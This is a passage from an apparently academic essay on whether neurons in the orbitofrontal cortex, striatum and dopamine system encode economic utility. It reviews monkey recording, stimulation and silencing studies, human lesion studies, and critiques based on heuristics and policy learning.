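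Another test compared two gambles that both averaged 0.65 millilitres. One offered 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres, and the other offered 0.1 or 1.2. The riskier gamble had a higher expected utility according to the curves. The monkeys valued it more in their choices, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the picture that represented it.

Of these recordings, this one comes closest to supporting the identity claim. The experimenters derived the utility curve from choices made in separate trials, using a method that follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the neurons' firing matched the curve's shape as well as its order. Firing rates are cardinal, but equal steps in firing need not represent equal steps in utility. Here they appeared to, at least for better-than-expected outcomes. For disappointing outcomes, the relationship was not significant in the population as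 a whole. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because the cells already fire slowly and have little room to fire less.

However, every gamble used to draw or check the main curve had even odds, so the test doesn't show that the monkeys or their neurons weighted other probabilities correctly. Even odds could also have distorted the curve if the monkeys gave the better prize too much weight, although Stauffer and colleagues argue that a constant probability can't have done so. A monkey that gave the better prize a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would have a utility of 0.6 at the first certainty equivalent, where the method records 0.5. At the next two points, its utility would be 0.36 and 0.84, where the method records 0.25 and 0.75. A straight utility function would then appear to bend upwards.

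Results from two laboratories also differ. Rustichini and colleagues found that the firing rates of offer value cells in OFC rose almost linearly with juice volume, while Stauffer and colleagues measured S-shaped utility curves. If both results held for one animal over the same amounts, those OFC cells would not be encoding its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. But the studies used different animals and tasks, and a short stretch of a curve can look straight. Recording from both offer value cells and dopamine neurons in an animal whose utility curve is known would settle whether the results conflict.

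The utility curve itself may change with the range of rewards on offer. When Stauffer and colleagues measured it again over a narrower range, from 0 to 0.5 millilitres, they found only the upward bend that the full curve had at small amounts, which suggests that the curve had not simply rescaled to fit the new range. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* (2021), by contrast, reports that utility curves measured from gambles did adapt to the amounts on offer, and compares this with OFC recordings in which both the neurons and the monkeys' valuations partially adapted. If utility does adapt, range adaptation would no longer distinguish the neural signal from it, but neither would be fixed.

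### Axioms for brain activity

Representation theorems start from conditions on choices, and the same method works for brain activity. In 2010 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, working with Glimcher and the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge, applied it to the hypothesis that certain brain signals encode the difference between actual and expected reward. Researchers usually test this hypothesis by assuming a formula for reward, calculating the differences, and checking whether they correlate with the brain signals. If the test fails, the hypothesis may be false or the formula may be wrong.

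Caplin and colleagues instead tested conditions that any such signal must meet, whatever the formula. For example, if winning $5 produces more activity than losing $5 after one lottery, it must do so after every lottery in which both are possible. If a win produces more activity after lottery P than after lottery Q, a loss must too, because in both cases the person expected less from P. Outcomes that the person fully expected must all produce the same activity, since none is a surprise. Single dopamine neurons seem to meet this last condition, as *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they don't respond to a fully predicted reward.

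Using fMRI, Caplin and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, satisfied the conditions. In a companion paper, they found that activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe, violated them, so no reward formula could make it a signal of this kind. The method can rule out a whole family of models at once, but it shares the limits of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Activity that satisfies the conditions can be described by some reward function, and a constructivist could say the same about this function as about utility. The conditions also concern only which responses are larger, so they don't determine the size of the differences between rewards.

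*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) applied a similar approach to single neurons. Monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks, and the amount of each drink could be varied separately. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 millilitres of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.3 millilitres of blackcurrant with 0.3 of grape. On a graph with the amount of one drink on each axis, an indifference curve joins all the bundles that an animal finds equally good. The animal prefers bundles on curves further from the origin.

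A neuron that encodes utility should respond equally to all bundles on the same curve, and its firing should consistently rise or consistently fall from each curve to the next. When the monkeys chose between two bundles that both contained something, 152 of 391 task-related neurons (39%) met these conditions. They met them even when the better bundle contained less of one drink, so they weren't just tracking the amount of blackcurrant or grape. Another 57 neurons distinguished between the curves but also between bundles on the same curve. Many others encoded the amount of only one drink.

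Pastor-Bernier and colleagues classified a neuron as responding equally along a curve if they found no significant difference between its responses, so a neuron could pass the test because its responses were too noisy to reveal a difference. Two further results reduce this concern. A computer program trained on the neurons' combined responses could distinguish bundles on different curves with more than 80% accuracy, but did no better than chance with bundles on the same curve. The experimenters also drew curves from the neural responses alone and then tested 396 new bundles. More than 90% of the responses to the new bundles fell within the expected margin of error. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) reports signals with the same pattern in human brain scans, using bundles of two milkshakes.

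The monkey experiment also tested an axiom from the economist Kenneth Arrow, which requires the best of three options to remain the best when one of the others is removed. Of 56 neurons, 30 responded more to the preferred bundle than to its rival both with and without the third bundle. In 16 of the 30, the response to the preferred bundle didn't change significantly when the third bundle was removed. In the other 14 it did, so nearly half of the neurons that ranked the bundles correctly seem not to have encoded a fixed value for the best one.

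These results support an ordinal utility function. If we squared every firing rate in the experiment, the neurons would still pass the same tests, but the gaps between the curves would change.

### Neurons that distort probabilities

Expected utility theory has a further requirement that even odds can't test. The value of a lottery must rise in proportion to the probability of winning. Allais's example shows that people violate this, and in 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory partly to explain why. In prospect theory, the chooser multiplies the value of a prize by a decision weight that can differ from its probability. For a lottery that pays an amount m with probability p and otherwise nothing, the two theories can be written as

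expected utility = p × m^α

prospect theory value = w(p) × m^α, where w(p) = e^(−δ × (−ln p)^γ)

The number α sets how the utility curve bends, and δ and γ set how the chooser distorts probabilities. If δ and γ are both 1, w(p) equals p and the formulas are the same.

Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, used 100 such lotteries, combining ten amounts of liquid with ten probabilities. Across more than 64,000 choices by two monkeys, they found that prospect theory described both animals better than expected utility did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. One monkey had an α of 0.80, a δ of 0.57 and a γ of 1.43, which means it treated a 50% chance as if it were about 71%, and a 10% chance as if it were about 15%. Such a large distortion at 50% gives reason to question the assumption behind Stauffer and colleagues'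 curves, although their monkeys were trained differently and may have weighted probabilities differently.

In separate trials, the monkeys only looked at one lottery at a time while the experimenters recorded 686 neurons in the striatum and the OFC. In 164 of them (24%), the firing rose with both the amount and the probability, or fell with both. The experimenters fitted four formulas to the firing of these neurons: expected value (probability × amount), expected utility and two versions of prospect theory. The more flexible version of prospect theory fitted best in both parts of the striatum and in the central OFC. In the medial OFC, which had fewer suitable responses, no formula was clearly best.

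Few of the neurons matched the monkey's behaviour on their own. About half of the responses fitted a utility curve that bent downwards and a weighting curve that was S-shaped, unlike either animal's. Another 9% fitted a utility curve that bent sharply upwards. A simulated chooser behaved roughly like the monkeys only when Imaizumi and colleagues added the groups together, subtracting the cells that fired less for better lotteries. Its α was 0.49, compared with 0.80 in one animal and 0.52 in the other, and its δ was 0.50, compared with 0.57 in both.

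The result is impressive because the neural data came from trials without any choice. But the experimenters recorded only about 100 to 120 trials per neuron, so they saw most lotteries just once, and they fitted up to five parameters to each cell. Some of the variation among neurons may therefore be error. The experimenters also chose how to combine the cells, and nobody has shown that the brain combines them in the same way. The experiment tested only gains, because juice can't be taken back once a monkey has drunk it. In *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, Yang, Li and Stuphorn (2022) tested losses too by having monkeys gamble with tokens, which can be taken away. They found neurons that encoded the animal's current wealth, and they also found value signals that were more sensitive to losses than to gains.

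These findings support the modest realist claim, because the signals depart from expected utility in much the same way as the choices do, as one would expect if the signals helped to produce the choices. But they count against the identity claim, at least if it concerns von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A realist could switch to one of the representation theorems that economists have proved for preferences with distorted probabilities, but she would then be choosing the theorem to fit the signal, and she would no longer mean by "utility" what von Neumann and Morgenstern meant in 1944.

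### Formulas that fit the same choices

Neural data would be especially useful if they could distinguish between theories that predict the same choices. Suppose a lottery pays m with probability p. In one theory, a chooser values it at p × √m, which is expected utility with a utility curve that bends downwards. In a rival theory, she values it at p² × m, with a straight utility curve and distorted probabilities. The second value is always the square of the first, so the two theories rank all single-prize lotteries the same way.

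| Lottery | p × √m | p² × m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance of 4 units | 1 | 1 |
| 4 units for certain | 2 | 4 |
| 50% chance of 16 units | 2 | 4 |

Neural recordings can distinguish p × √m from p² × m, even though these choices can't. If a neuron's firing rises by 10 spikes per second for the first two lotteries and 20 for the last two, it matches p × √m. If it rises by 10 for the first two and 40 for the last two, it matches p² × m.

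However, the recordings only distinguish between mathematical forms for the cell's firing. Concluding that the chooser's utility has the same form requires assuming that firing rises linearly with utility, which Imaizumi and colleagues build into their equation. A cell could instead encode p × √m on a stretched scale and fire four times as much when utility doubles. Elliott raised the same difficulty about formats for probabilities, and a better electrode won't remove it. Evidence about how later neurons use the signal might. For instance, if they average the firing for several prizes, or if equal gaps in firing make choices equally reliable, that would be a reason to treat equal gaps in firing as equal gaps in utility.

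In this example, asking for more choices is an easier way to tell the two theories apart than scanning the brain. Take a lottery with an even chance of 1 unit or 4. Under the first theory, its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, the same as that of 2.25 units for certain. Under the second, if the better prize gets its weight of 0.25 and the worse one the remaining 0.75, the lottery is worth only 1.75 units. Someone who chooses the lottery over 2 units for certain therefore fits the first theory and not the second.

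Some ties are unbreakable by any choice. Suppose a chooser's utility for an amount x is x − 0.1x², for amounts below 5. The expected utility of any lottery is then exactly

mean − 0.1 × (mean² + variance)

Two brains could maximize the same utility function, and so make the same choices, but calculate the value of a lottery differently. One might average the utilities of the prizes, while the other might combine the prizes' mean and variance, a measure of risk. A neuron that encoded the final value would fire identically in both, so researchers have to look for neurons that encode the quantities used to calculate it. O'Neill and Schultz (2015), in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found OFC neurons that encode the riskiness of a reward mostly separately from its value. If such cells turned out to feed into the value signal, that would favour the second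 method.

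## Whether changing the signals changes choices

Suppose a monkey's striatum computes the values of two juices and selects the better one, while the OFC only receives a copy of the values. Recordings from this OFC could look the same as recordings from an OFC that makes the choice. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to add or remove activity there.

Researchers can add activity to test whether the signals can influence a choice, or remove it to test whether the animal can choose without them. Removal is harder to interpret because an animal that chooses badly without its OFC may just be less motivated or no longer understand the offers. If it still chooses well, it may be relying on another region.

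### Adding value with an electrode

An electrode can pass a current into the brain as well as record from it, and the current makes nearby neurons fire. In one part of the visual cortex, neurons that respond to the same direction of motion sit together in columns, so stimulating one column makes a monkey more likely to report motion in that direction. The OFC has no such columns. Neurons that signal the value of grape juice are mixed with neurons that signal the value of peppermint tea, so a current that raises one value should also raise the other.

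*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reported two ways around this problem. In the first experiment, the researchers offered monkeys two juices one after the other, for half a second each. On about half of the trials, they passed a current of at least 100 microamps (usually 125) into the OFC during one of the offers. When the current came during the first offer (29 sessions), the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. When it came during the second offer (25 sessions), their choices shifted towards the first and also became less consistent. The exchange rate between the juices did not change systematically. The shift was weaker at 50 microamps and absent at 25.

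The direction of the shift is puzzling, because a current makes neurons fire more, which should help the offer on the screen. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee asked about this and the experimenters gave two possible explanations. Neurons for the juice on the screen are already firing fast and have less room to speed up, so the current may add more value to the other juice. A strong current may also trigger spikes that travel backwards along a neuron's fibre and cancel the natural ones. Another referee warned that strong currents excite fibres that only pass through the region, so the disruption could have occurred elsewhere.

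The second experiment is more convincing because it tested a precise prediction. Both juices appeared together for one second, and a weaker current of 50 microamps flowed throughout. The prediction relied on range adaptation. Because each group of offer value cells adapts to its own juice, the same number of extra spikes should represent more value for the juice with the wider range. If values are in drops of juice B, the predicted effect is

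change in relative value = f × (range of A − range of B)

where f is the extra firing as a fraction of the cells' full firing range. Suppose that offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 drops of B, offers of B are worth between 0 and 5, and f is 0.04. The current then adds 0.4 to the value of A and 0.2 to the value of B. If 1A was worth 2B without the current, it is worth 2.2B with it, because 2 + 0.4 = 2.2 + 0.2. If the offers of B instead ran up to 20, the same current would favour B, and 1A would be worth only 1.6B.

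Ballesta and colleagues ran 97 sessions with two monkeys. As predicted, the current shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more. The correlation was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference in range accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, they kept the same juices and left the electrode in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The shift typically changed in the predicted direction. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when they choose something more valuable.

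The monkeys were probably not just confused and falling back on their usual choice. The juice with the wider range was often also the one the monkey chose more, but the relationship was no weaker in 31 sessions in which the monkeys chose the two juices about equally often. A general disturbance also seems unlikely to push choices towards A or B depending on the amounts on offer.

The result also bears on Rustichini and colleagues' proposal that later synapses correct for range adaptation. If the next stage compared raw firing rates, equal numbers of extra spikes for A and B would have cancelled out. The current could favour the juice with the wider range only if each spike from that juice's cells had a larger effect on the comparison. This is indirect evidence that the rescaled quantity, which the realist needs as a common scale, affects choices.

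### Valuing and comparing

The current must also have acted on other cell groups, because they lie among the offer value cells. Ballesta and colleagues attribute the shift to offer value cells by elimination. Chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to, so extra firing in either group should not favour the juice with the wider range. The argument is reasonable but depends on a theory of what each group does, and many OFC neurons belong to none of the groups. About a quarter of offer value cells also fire more slowly for better offers, so the current presumably made those cells signal less value. The experiment shows that activity in this mixed population can shift choices as the theory predicts, but it cannot isolate any one group's contribution.

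It also doesn't show where the brain compares the values. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) looked for a current that would disturb the comparison without changing the values. They again offered the juices one at a time, but used a current of only 5 to 15 microamps. A monkey can value each offer as it appears, but it can't compare the two until it has seen the second.

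The weak current made choices less consistent when applied during the second offer (42 sessions) but not during the first (49 sessions). Stimulation during the second offer did not systematically change the exchange rate between the juices or favour either position in the sequence. The monkeys were no slower, did not fail more trials and were no more likely to repeat their previous choice. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the OFC takes part in the comparison, because a current that merely made the values noisier should have had the same effect during the first offer.

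This conclusion is less secure because choices became less consistent at 5 to 15 microamps and at 125, but not at 25 or 50. The experimenters speculate that a very weak current mainly excites inhibitory neurons and upsets the balance that the comparison depends on, whereas a medium current excites both inhibitory and excitatory neurons and preserves the balance. They did not test this by recording the neurons' responses to the current.

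If valuing and comparing are separate steps, an animal can value the options correctly and still choose the wrong one. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (Shi, Ballesta and colleagues, 2022) reports that, over 241 recording sessions, two monkeys tended to favour whichever juice was offered second. Their offer value cells did not assign that juice a higher value, and the bias appeared only during the comparison. An economist who infers values from choices could not tell whether the monkeys liked a juice more when it came second or just chose it by mistake. The recordings can distinguish these possibilities, so the neural values contain information that the choices lack. But the result also counts against Wu and Glimcher's claim that subjective value should always agree with choice.

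### Choices that no utility function can describe

Most of the evidence on whether people need the vmPFC to choose comes from patients with damage to it. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, gave such patients a consistency test from experimental economics. The test shows whether any utility function could describe a person's choices, so the result doesn't depend on what the person likes.

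Suppose a woman always prefers more chocolate to less and more juice to less. Offered six chocolate bars or three cartons of juice, she takes the juice. Offered three bars or six cartons, she takes the bars. A utility function would have to satisfy

u(3 cartons) ≥ u(6 bars) > u(3 bars) ≥ u(6 cartons) > u(3 cartons)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, a later version of Houthakker's condition, rules out circles of this kind. People with vmPFC damage violated the axiom more often than people without it.

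The violations could have two causes, so the region's connection to utility theory may be less direct than it seems. The patients might have had no stable values to maximize, or their values might have fluctuated from one choice to the next. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the higher-ranked item of any pair 95% of the time. If she chooses once from each pair, her choices will form a circle about 5% of the time. If she picks the higher-ranked item only 80% of the time, this rises to 16%, although her underlying ranking hasn't changed.

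Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. Kable had also worked on the 2011 study. They tested 13 people with damage in this area, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each person chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bar brands and gambles. There were ten pairs in each category, and each pair was presented 15 times.

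The repetitions made it possible to test a model in which a person always chooses according to a ranking, but the ranking can vary from trial to trial. If she picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, at least 60% of her rankings must put A above B and B above C, so she must pick A over C at least 60% of the time. The test is demanding because, with five items, only 5% of all possible sets of choice percentages meet every condition of this kind.

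Yu and colleagues found no significant violations in 39 tests of people with vmPFC damage, and six in 90 tests of healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. In a model of the decision process fitted to choices and response times, people with vmPFC damage differed from both other groups only in how noisy the process was. In separate choices between pairs that each appeared once, 9.9% of choices by people with vmPFC damage formed circles, compared with 5.7% in healthy people. The rate was 9.1% in people with other frontal damage, so the problem was not specific to the vmPFC.

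These results change what we can conclude from the 2011 finding. They suggest that the vmPFC helps keep preferences steady, but that people can still have and pursue preferences when it is damaged. A realist who located utility entirely in the vmPFC would have expected much worse impairment. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review of studies of vmPFC damage, likewise reports that any effects on consistency are small and that patients still make decisions readily.

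Other studies of patients suggest a more specific role. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, people with vmPFC damage ate one food until they were full of it, but then kept choosing actions that earned more of it. They rated the pleasantness of the food normally, so they could still judge its worth, but that judgement no longer influenced their actions. This fits the modest realist claim quite well, because it suggests that the vmPFC does more than register how much someone likes something.

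Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex can also make decisions less biased. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage to one side of this region and one person with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on the outcome. Irrelevant features of the situation, such as the size of the previous bet, influenced healthy people's bets more than the patients' bets. If the vmPFC carries values that depend on context, losing it could make choices noisier in one task and less biased in another.

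Brain damage is a crude intervention, though. It rarely follows the borders of a region, it can cut fibres that connect other regions, and the patients' brains have usually had time to adapt. Temporarily silencing a brain region in animals avoids some of these problems.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, injected the OFC of two monkeys, on both sides of the brain, with a drug that silences neurons. The monkeys chose between offers of one, two or four drops of liquid that required one, two or four rounds of work. With the drug, they took the worse offer more often, but only when the two offers were close in value. They also took longer to choose, mainly on these difficult choices, which suggests that the drug had not simply slowed their movements.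 However, a loss of concentration would also affect difficult choices first. The monkeys still performed well on easy choices, which means that either the drug missed some OFC neurons or other brain regions could support those choices.

Experiments in rats gave a more surprising result. In 2017, Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and their colleagues used light to silence the lateral OFC of rats that had learned to weigh a reward's type against its amount, and the rats' choices did not change. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues silenced the medial OFC in the same task, again without effect. The silencing did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a different task, where they had to make more and more responses for each reward, which shows that it worked.

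In mice, Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite. Their mice smelled two odours at once, one from each side. Each odour identified a drink, and in most of the experiments a stronger odour meant a larger amount. On randomly selected trials, the experimenters shut down the lateral OFC by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. In all seven mice, choices became noisier and the exchange rate between the drinks varied much more from session to session. The same light had no such effect in three mice whose neurons did not respond to it. With the lateral OFC shut down, the mice tended to fall back on simple habits, such as licking on one side or choosing the same drink as before.

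The erratic exchange rates are weaker evidence of altered values than they seem. The exchange rate is e^(−c/s), so it depends on s, the steepness of the choice curve. If silencing halves s and leaves c unchanged, an exchange rate of 2.4 becomes 2.4², or about 5.8. If s falls to a quarter of its original value, the rate becomes about 33. A mouse that attends less to the amounts can therefore appear to have very different values, even if it likes each drink as much as before.

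### Why the rodent results disagree

A difference between species can't be the whole explanation, because results in rats also conflict. One laboratory's rats chose normally without the OFC, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that rats needed the OFC for economic choices, and in particular its connection to the dorsomedial striatum.

Training is a more plausible explanation. A rat that has made the same choice hundreds of times may no longer need to work out what the options are worth. Gardner and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by giving trained rats new choices. Silencing the lateral OFC did little harm when the rats were offered new amounts of a familiar pair of foods, but it interfered when familiar foods appeared in a new pair and the rats had to work out which they preferred. This suggests the OFC helps establish a preference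 that other regions can then apply. But training cannot explain everything, because silencing still impaired the mice and monkeys, which were also well practised.

The region matters less than one might expect. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the part of the OFC that is the likely counterpart of the monkey region where Padoa-Schioppa recorded, and Gardner's group silenced that same part first. However, silencing the lateral and medial OFC in separate experiments leaves open the possibility that each can compensate for the other.

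Differences between the tasks may matter more. The mice had to judge the strength of two odours on every trial. The OFC receives information about smell, so silencing it could have made the offers harder to judge without affecting the values. Kuwabara and colleagues restricted the silencing to the OFC in five of the mice, which rules out a direct effect on the nearby olfactory bulb but not an effect on how the OFC processes smell.

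In 2022, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody offered a different account of the OFC's role. In their task, a rat chose one of two ports, which led, with some uncertainty, to one of two other ports where it might receive a reward. The rat needed the values of the first two ports to choose between them, and it learned by comparing the outcome with the value of the port it had reached. OFC neurons mainly encoded the values needed for learning, and silencing them affected how the rats learned from outcomes more than how they used existing values to choose. These values still influence choices, but only later ones, through what the rat learns.

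Learning cannot explain the stimulation results in monkeys. Ballesta and colleagues randomly mixed trials with and without current, so anything the monkeys learned from one kind of trial would have carried over to the other. The monkeys' choices still differed between the two, so the current affected the decision they were making at that moment. The monkeys also had to value a new combination of amounts on every trial, whereas Miller's rats relied on what they had learned from past rewards. The OFC may contribute directly to choices like the monkeys' and only indirectly to choices like the rats'.

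That would be enough for the modest realist claim, which does not require every choice to depend on the OFC. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other regions that represent subjective value and where disturbing activity changes decisions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum. These regions are a bigger problem for Wu and Glimcher's definition of subjective value as the firing rate of a specific population of neurons, since different populations may drive different choices. To test one population directly, an experimenter would have to activate only the cells for juice A. If those cells encode the juice's value and the animal uses them to choose, the animal should demand more drops of B before giving up a drop of A, and the experimenter should be able to calculate how many more from the extra spikes.

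## Other processes that would produce the same correlations

The stimulation experiments show that activity in the OFC can influence choices, but several things besides value could explain why that activity correlates with value. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not normally choose by value. They use "value" to mean a single number for how much an item is worth, on a cardinal scale that covers all goods and doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

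Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out numerical values when it has to, but doing so is hard and often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere, and she needs no exact values to decide. If two options are very similar, she can pick one at random or repeat an earlier choice. The modest realist claim requires only some internal measure of the options' worth, so a process that doesn't use value in Hayden and Niv's sense could still be compatible with it.

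### Comparing one attribute at a time

Hayden and Niv discuss the priority heuristic, a rule of thumb for making decisions without weighing everything. The psychologists Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed it in 2006. A person choosing between two gambles first compares the smallest amounts she could win. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the higher minimum. Otherwise she compares the chances of getting the minimum, and if these differ by less than ten percentage points, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

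This rule produces both of the common choices in Allais's example. The sure $2,400 beats the lottery that could pay nothing, because the minimums differ by $2,400. In the second pair, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing are 67% and 66%, so the choice depends on the top prize, which favors the 33% chance of $2,500. A person following this rule makes both choices without calculating a value, even though no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits the pair.

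Heuristics can also imitate a value calculation exactly. Take a 60% chance of 4 drops of juice and a 40% chance of 5 drops. One monkey multiplies, gets 2.4 and 2.0, and takes the first gamble. Another compares the attributes separately. The first gamble's probability is 20% above the average of the two (60 against 50), and its amount is 11% below the average (4 against 4.5). The relative difference in probability is larger, so this monkey goes by probability alone and also takes the first gamble. The two monkeys will always agree. If P and R are the average probability and amount, and p and r are how far the first gamble lies above those averages, then

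(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r) exactly when p/P + r/R > 0

Steven Piantadosi and Hayden made this argument in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) and extended it to neurons. A cell that encoded p/P + r/R would fire more as the first gamble got better, and an experimenter could easily conclude that it encoded the difference in value.

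Padoa-Schioppa replied that the heuristic can't handle his juices. Apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour, so a monkey has no difference in flavour to set against the difference in amount unless it first values the flavours. He added a second example in which each gamble has a cost, so that it is worth probability × amount − cost. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that the monkey could look up a stored number for each flavour, and that algebra removes the utility stage from the second example too. If c is how far the first gamble's cost lies above the average, the monkey should take that gamble when

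p/P + r/R > c / (P × R)

Both answers leave the realist partly right. A stored number for how much this monkey likes each flavour is a subjective measure of worth, even if the monkey never calculates a total for the whole offer. P × R is the average probability multiplied by the average amount, so the brain would still have to combine the two attributes, though not separately for each gamble.

The two methods predict the same choices, so choices cannot settle this dispute, but brain activity might. In Perkins and Rich's recordings, OFC neurons encoded whichever attribute the monkey was attending to, which favours separate comparisons. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek, 2024) reports that some people compare whole options and others compare attributes. Activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy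 best explained a person's choices, and a drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual strategy. If this is right, an experiment that averages scans across participants could report a value signal that only some of them have.

Even a crude shortcut can produce signals that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a new home. Roughly 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four and estimates those badly. If the site seems good enough, the scout signals its quality to the other bees. The swarm then decides mostly through recruitment, as each site's supporters attract more supporters. The scouts' signals correlate weakly with a site's overall value, but they are not value in Hayden and Niv's sense because they leave out most of the features that matter. A modest realist could still accept them as value signals,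 since they roughly measure how good the site is and help cause the swarm's choice.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

In policy learning, an animal learns which option to take by adjusting its tendency to take each action, without estimating the action's value. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with the actor–critic model, a standard algorithm for learning from reward. Some neuroscientists have linked the model to the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum. The model's critic estimates how much reward the situation yields on average, and its actor stores a weight for each action. An action's weight rises when it yields more reward than the critic's estimate and falls when it yields less.

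In their example, four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that starts by choosing at random gets 2.25 drops on average, so both of the three-drop actions turn out better than expected and their weights grow. One of them will get ahead by chance, and the animal will then take it more often, which pushes the critic's estimate towards 3. Once the estimate reaches 3, the other three-drop action is no better than expected, so nothing raises its weight. The weights may end at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then gets as much juice as it can, but the fourth action, which gives 3 drops, has the same weight as the first, which gives 1.

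Neurons that encoded these weights would still look like value neurons. The final weights have a correlation of 0.52 with the payoffs, and the weights Hayden and Niv imagine partway through learning (0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2) have a correlation of 0.67. An experimenter could distinguish stored values from weights by offering only the first and fourth actions. An animal that had stored the actions' values would take the fourth, while an animal that had only the final weights would have to guess.

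*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar experiment with 28 people. They learned about symbols in fixed pairs. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other won 50 cents 25% of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost 50 cents at the same rates. Afterwards, the participants chose between symbols from different pairs, with no money at stake. A symbol that won a quarter of the time was worth 12.5 cents on average, and one that lost a quarter of the time was worth −12.5 cents. Yet people picked the losing symbol more often than the winning one if they had seen the outcomes of both symbols after each choice during learning.

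Hayden and Niv regard this as evidence for policy learning. In their view, people carried over what they had learned to do, because the symbol that rarely lost had been the right choice in its pair and the symbol that rarely won had been the wrong one. Palminteri and colleagues reject this explanation. During learning, people chose the better symbol about equally often in the winning and the losing pairs. If they had only been repeating those habits, they should later have picked the two better symbols equally often. Instead, they more often picked the one that usually won.

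Palminteri and colleagues' own model learns values, but measures each outcome relative to the average for its pair, which is 25 cents in a winning pair and −25 cents in a losing pair. Relative to these averages, the symbol that rarely won is worth −12.5 cents and the one that rarely lost is worth +12.5, which reverses their order. People have to learn the averages from experience, so the adjustment is incomplete, and the model fitted to their choices gave values of −4.8 and +4.9 cents. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum also fitted this model better than one without the adjustment. The experiment therefore counts against a fixed common currency, but it doesn't show that people learned actions without values.

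Policy learning also needs a common scale for rewards. The critic compares expected and received rewards, so if an animal earns both food and water, the critic needs to measure both on the same scale. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense. But the animal would use this scale only to learn from outcomes, not to compare its options, so it wouldn't be enough for the modest realist claim.

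A neuron can also seem to encode an action's value by chance, because the estimated value changes slowly as an animal learns and the neuron's firing rate may drift slowly for unrelated reasons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports that such drifts cannot fully explain the value signals in the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. But these signals were mixed with others related to the decision, and neurons encoding the weights that an actor-critic model uses to choose actions could pass the same tests, because those weights also correlate with value.

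Policy learning is a more plausible alternative explanation in tasks with a few familiar options than in Padoa-Schioppa's, where the amounts on offer kept changing. An actor could learn a general rule for these offers, but the rule would have to reflect how much of one juice makes up for a drop of the other, which comes very close to valuing the juices.

### Identity, attention and goals

When an experiment has only a few options, neurons that identify the options can seem to encode their value. Suppose a neuron fires at arbitrary rates for three pictures that predict different rewards. The three rates can fall in six possible orders, and in two of them the rate rises or falls steadily with value. A third of such neurons would therefore appear to encode value, even if they only helped to tell the pictures apart. Hayden and Niv point out that the OFC contains neurons whose firing rises with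 value, neurons whose firing falls with it, and many others that do neither steadily.

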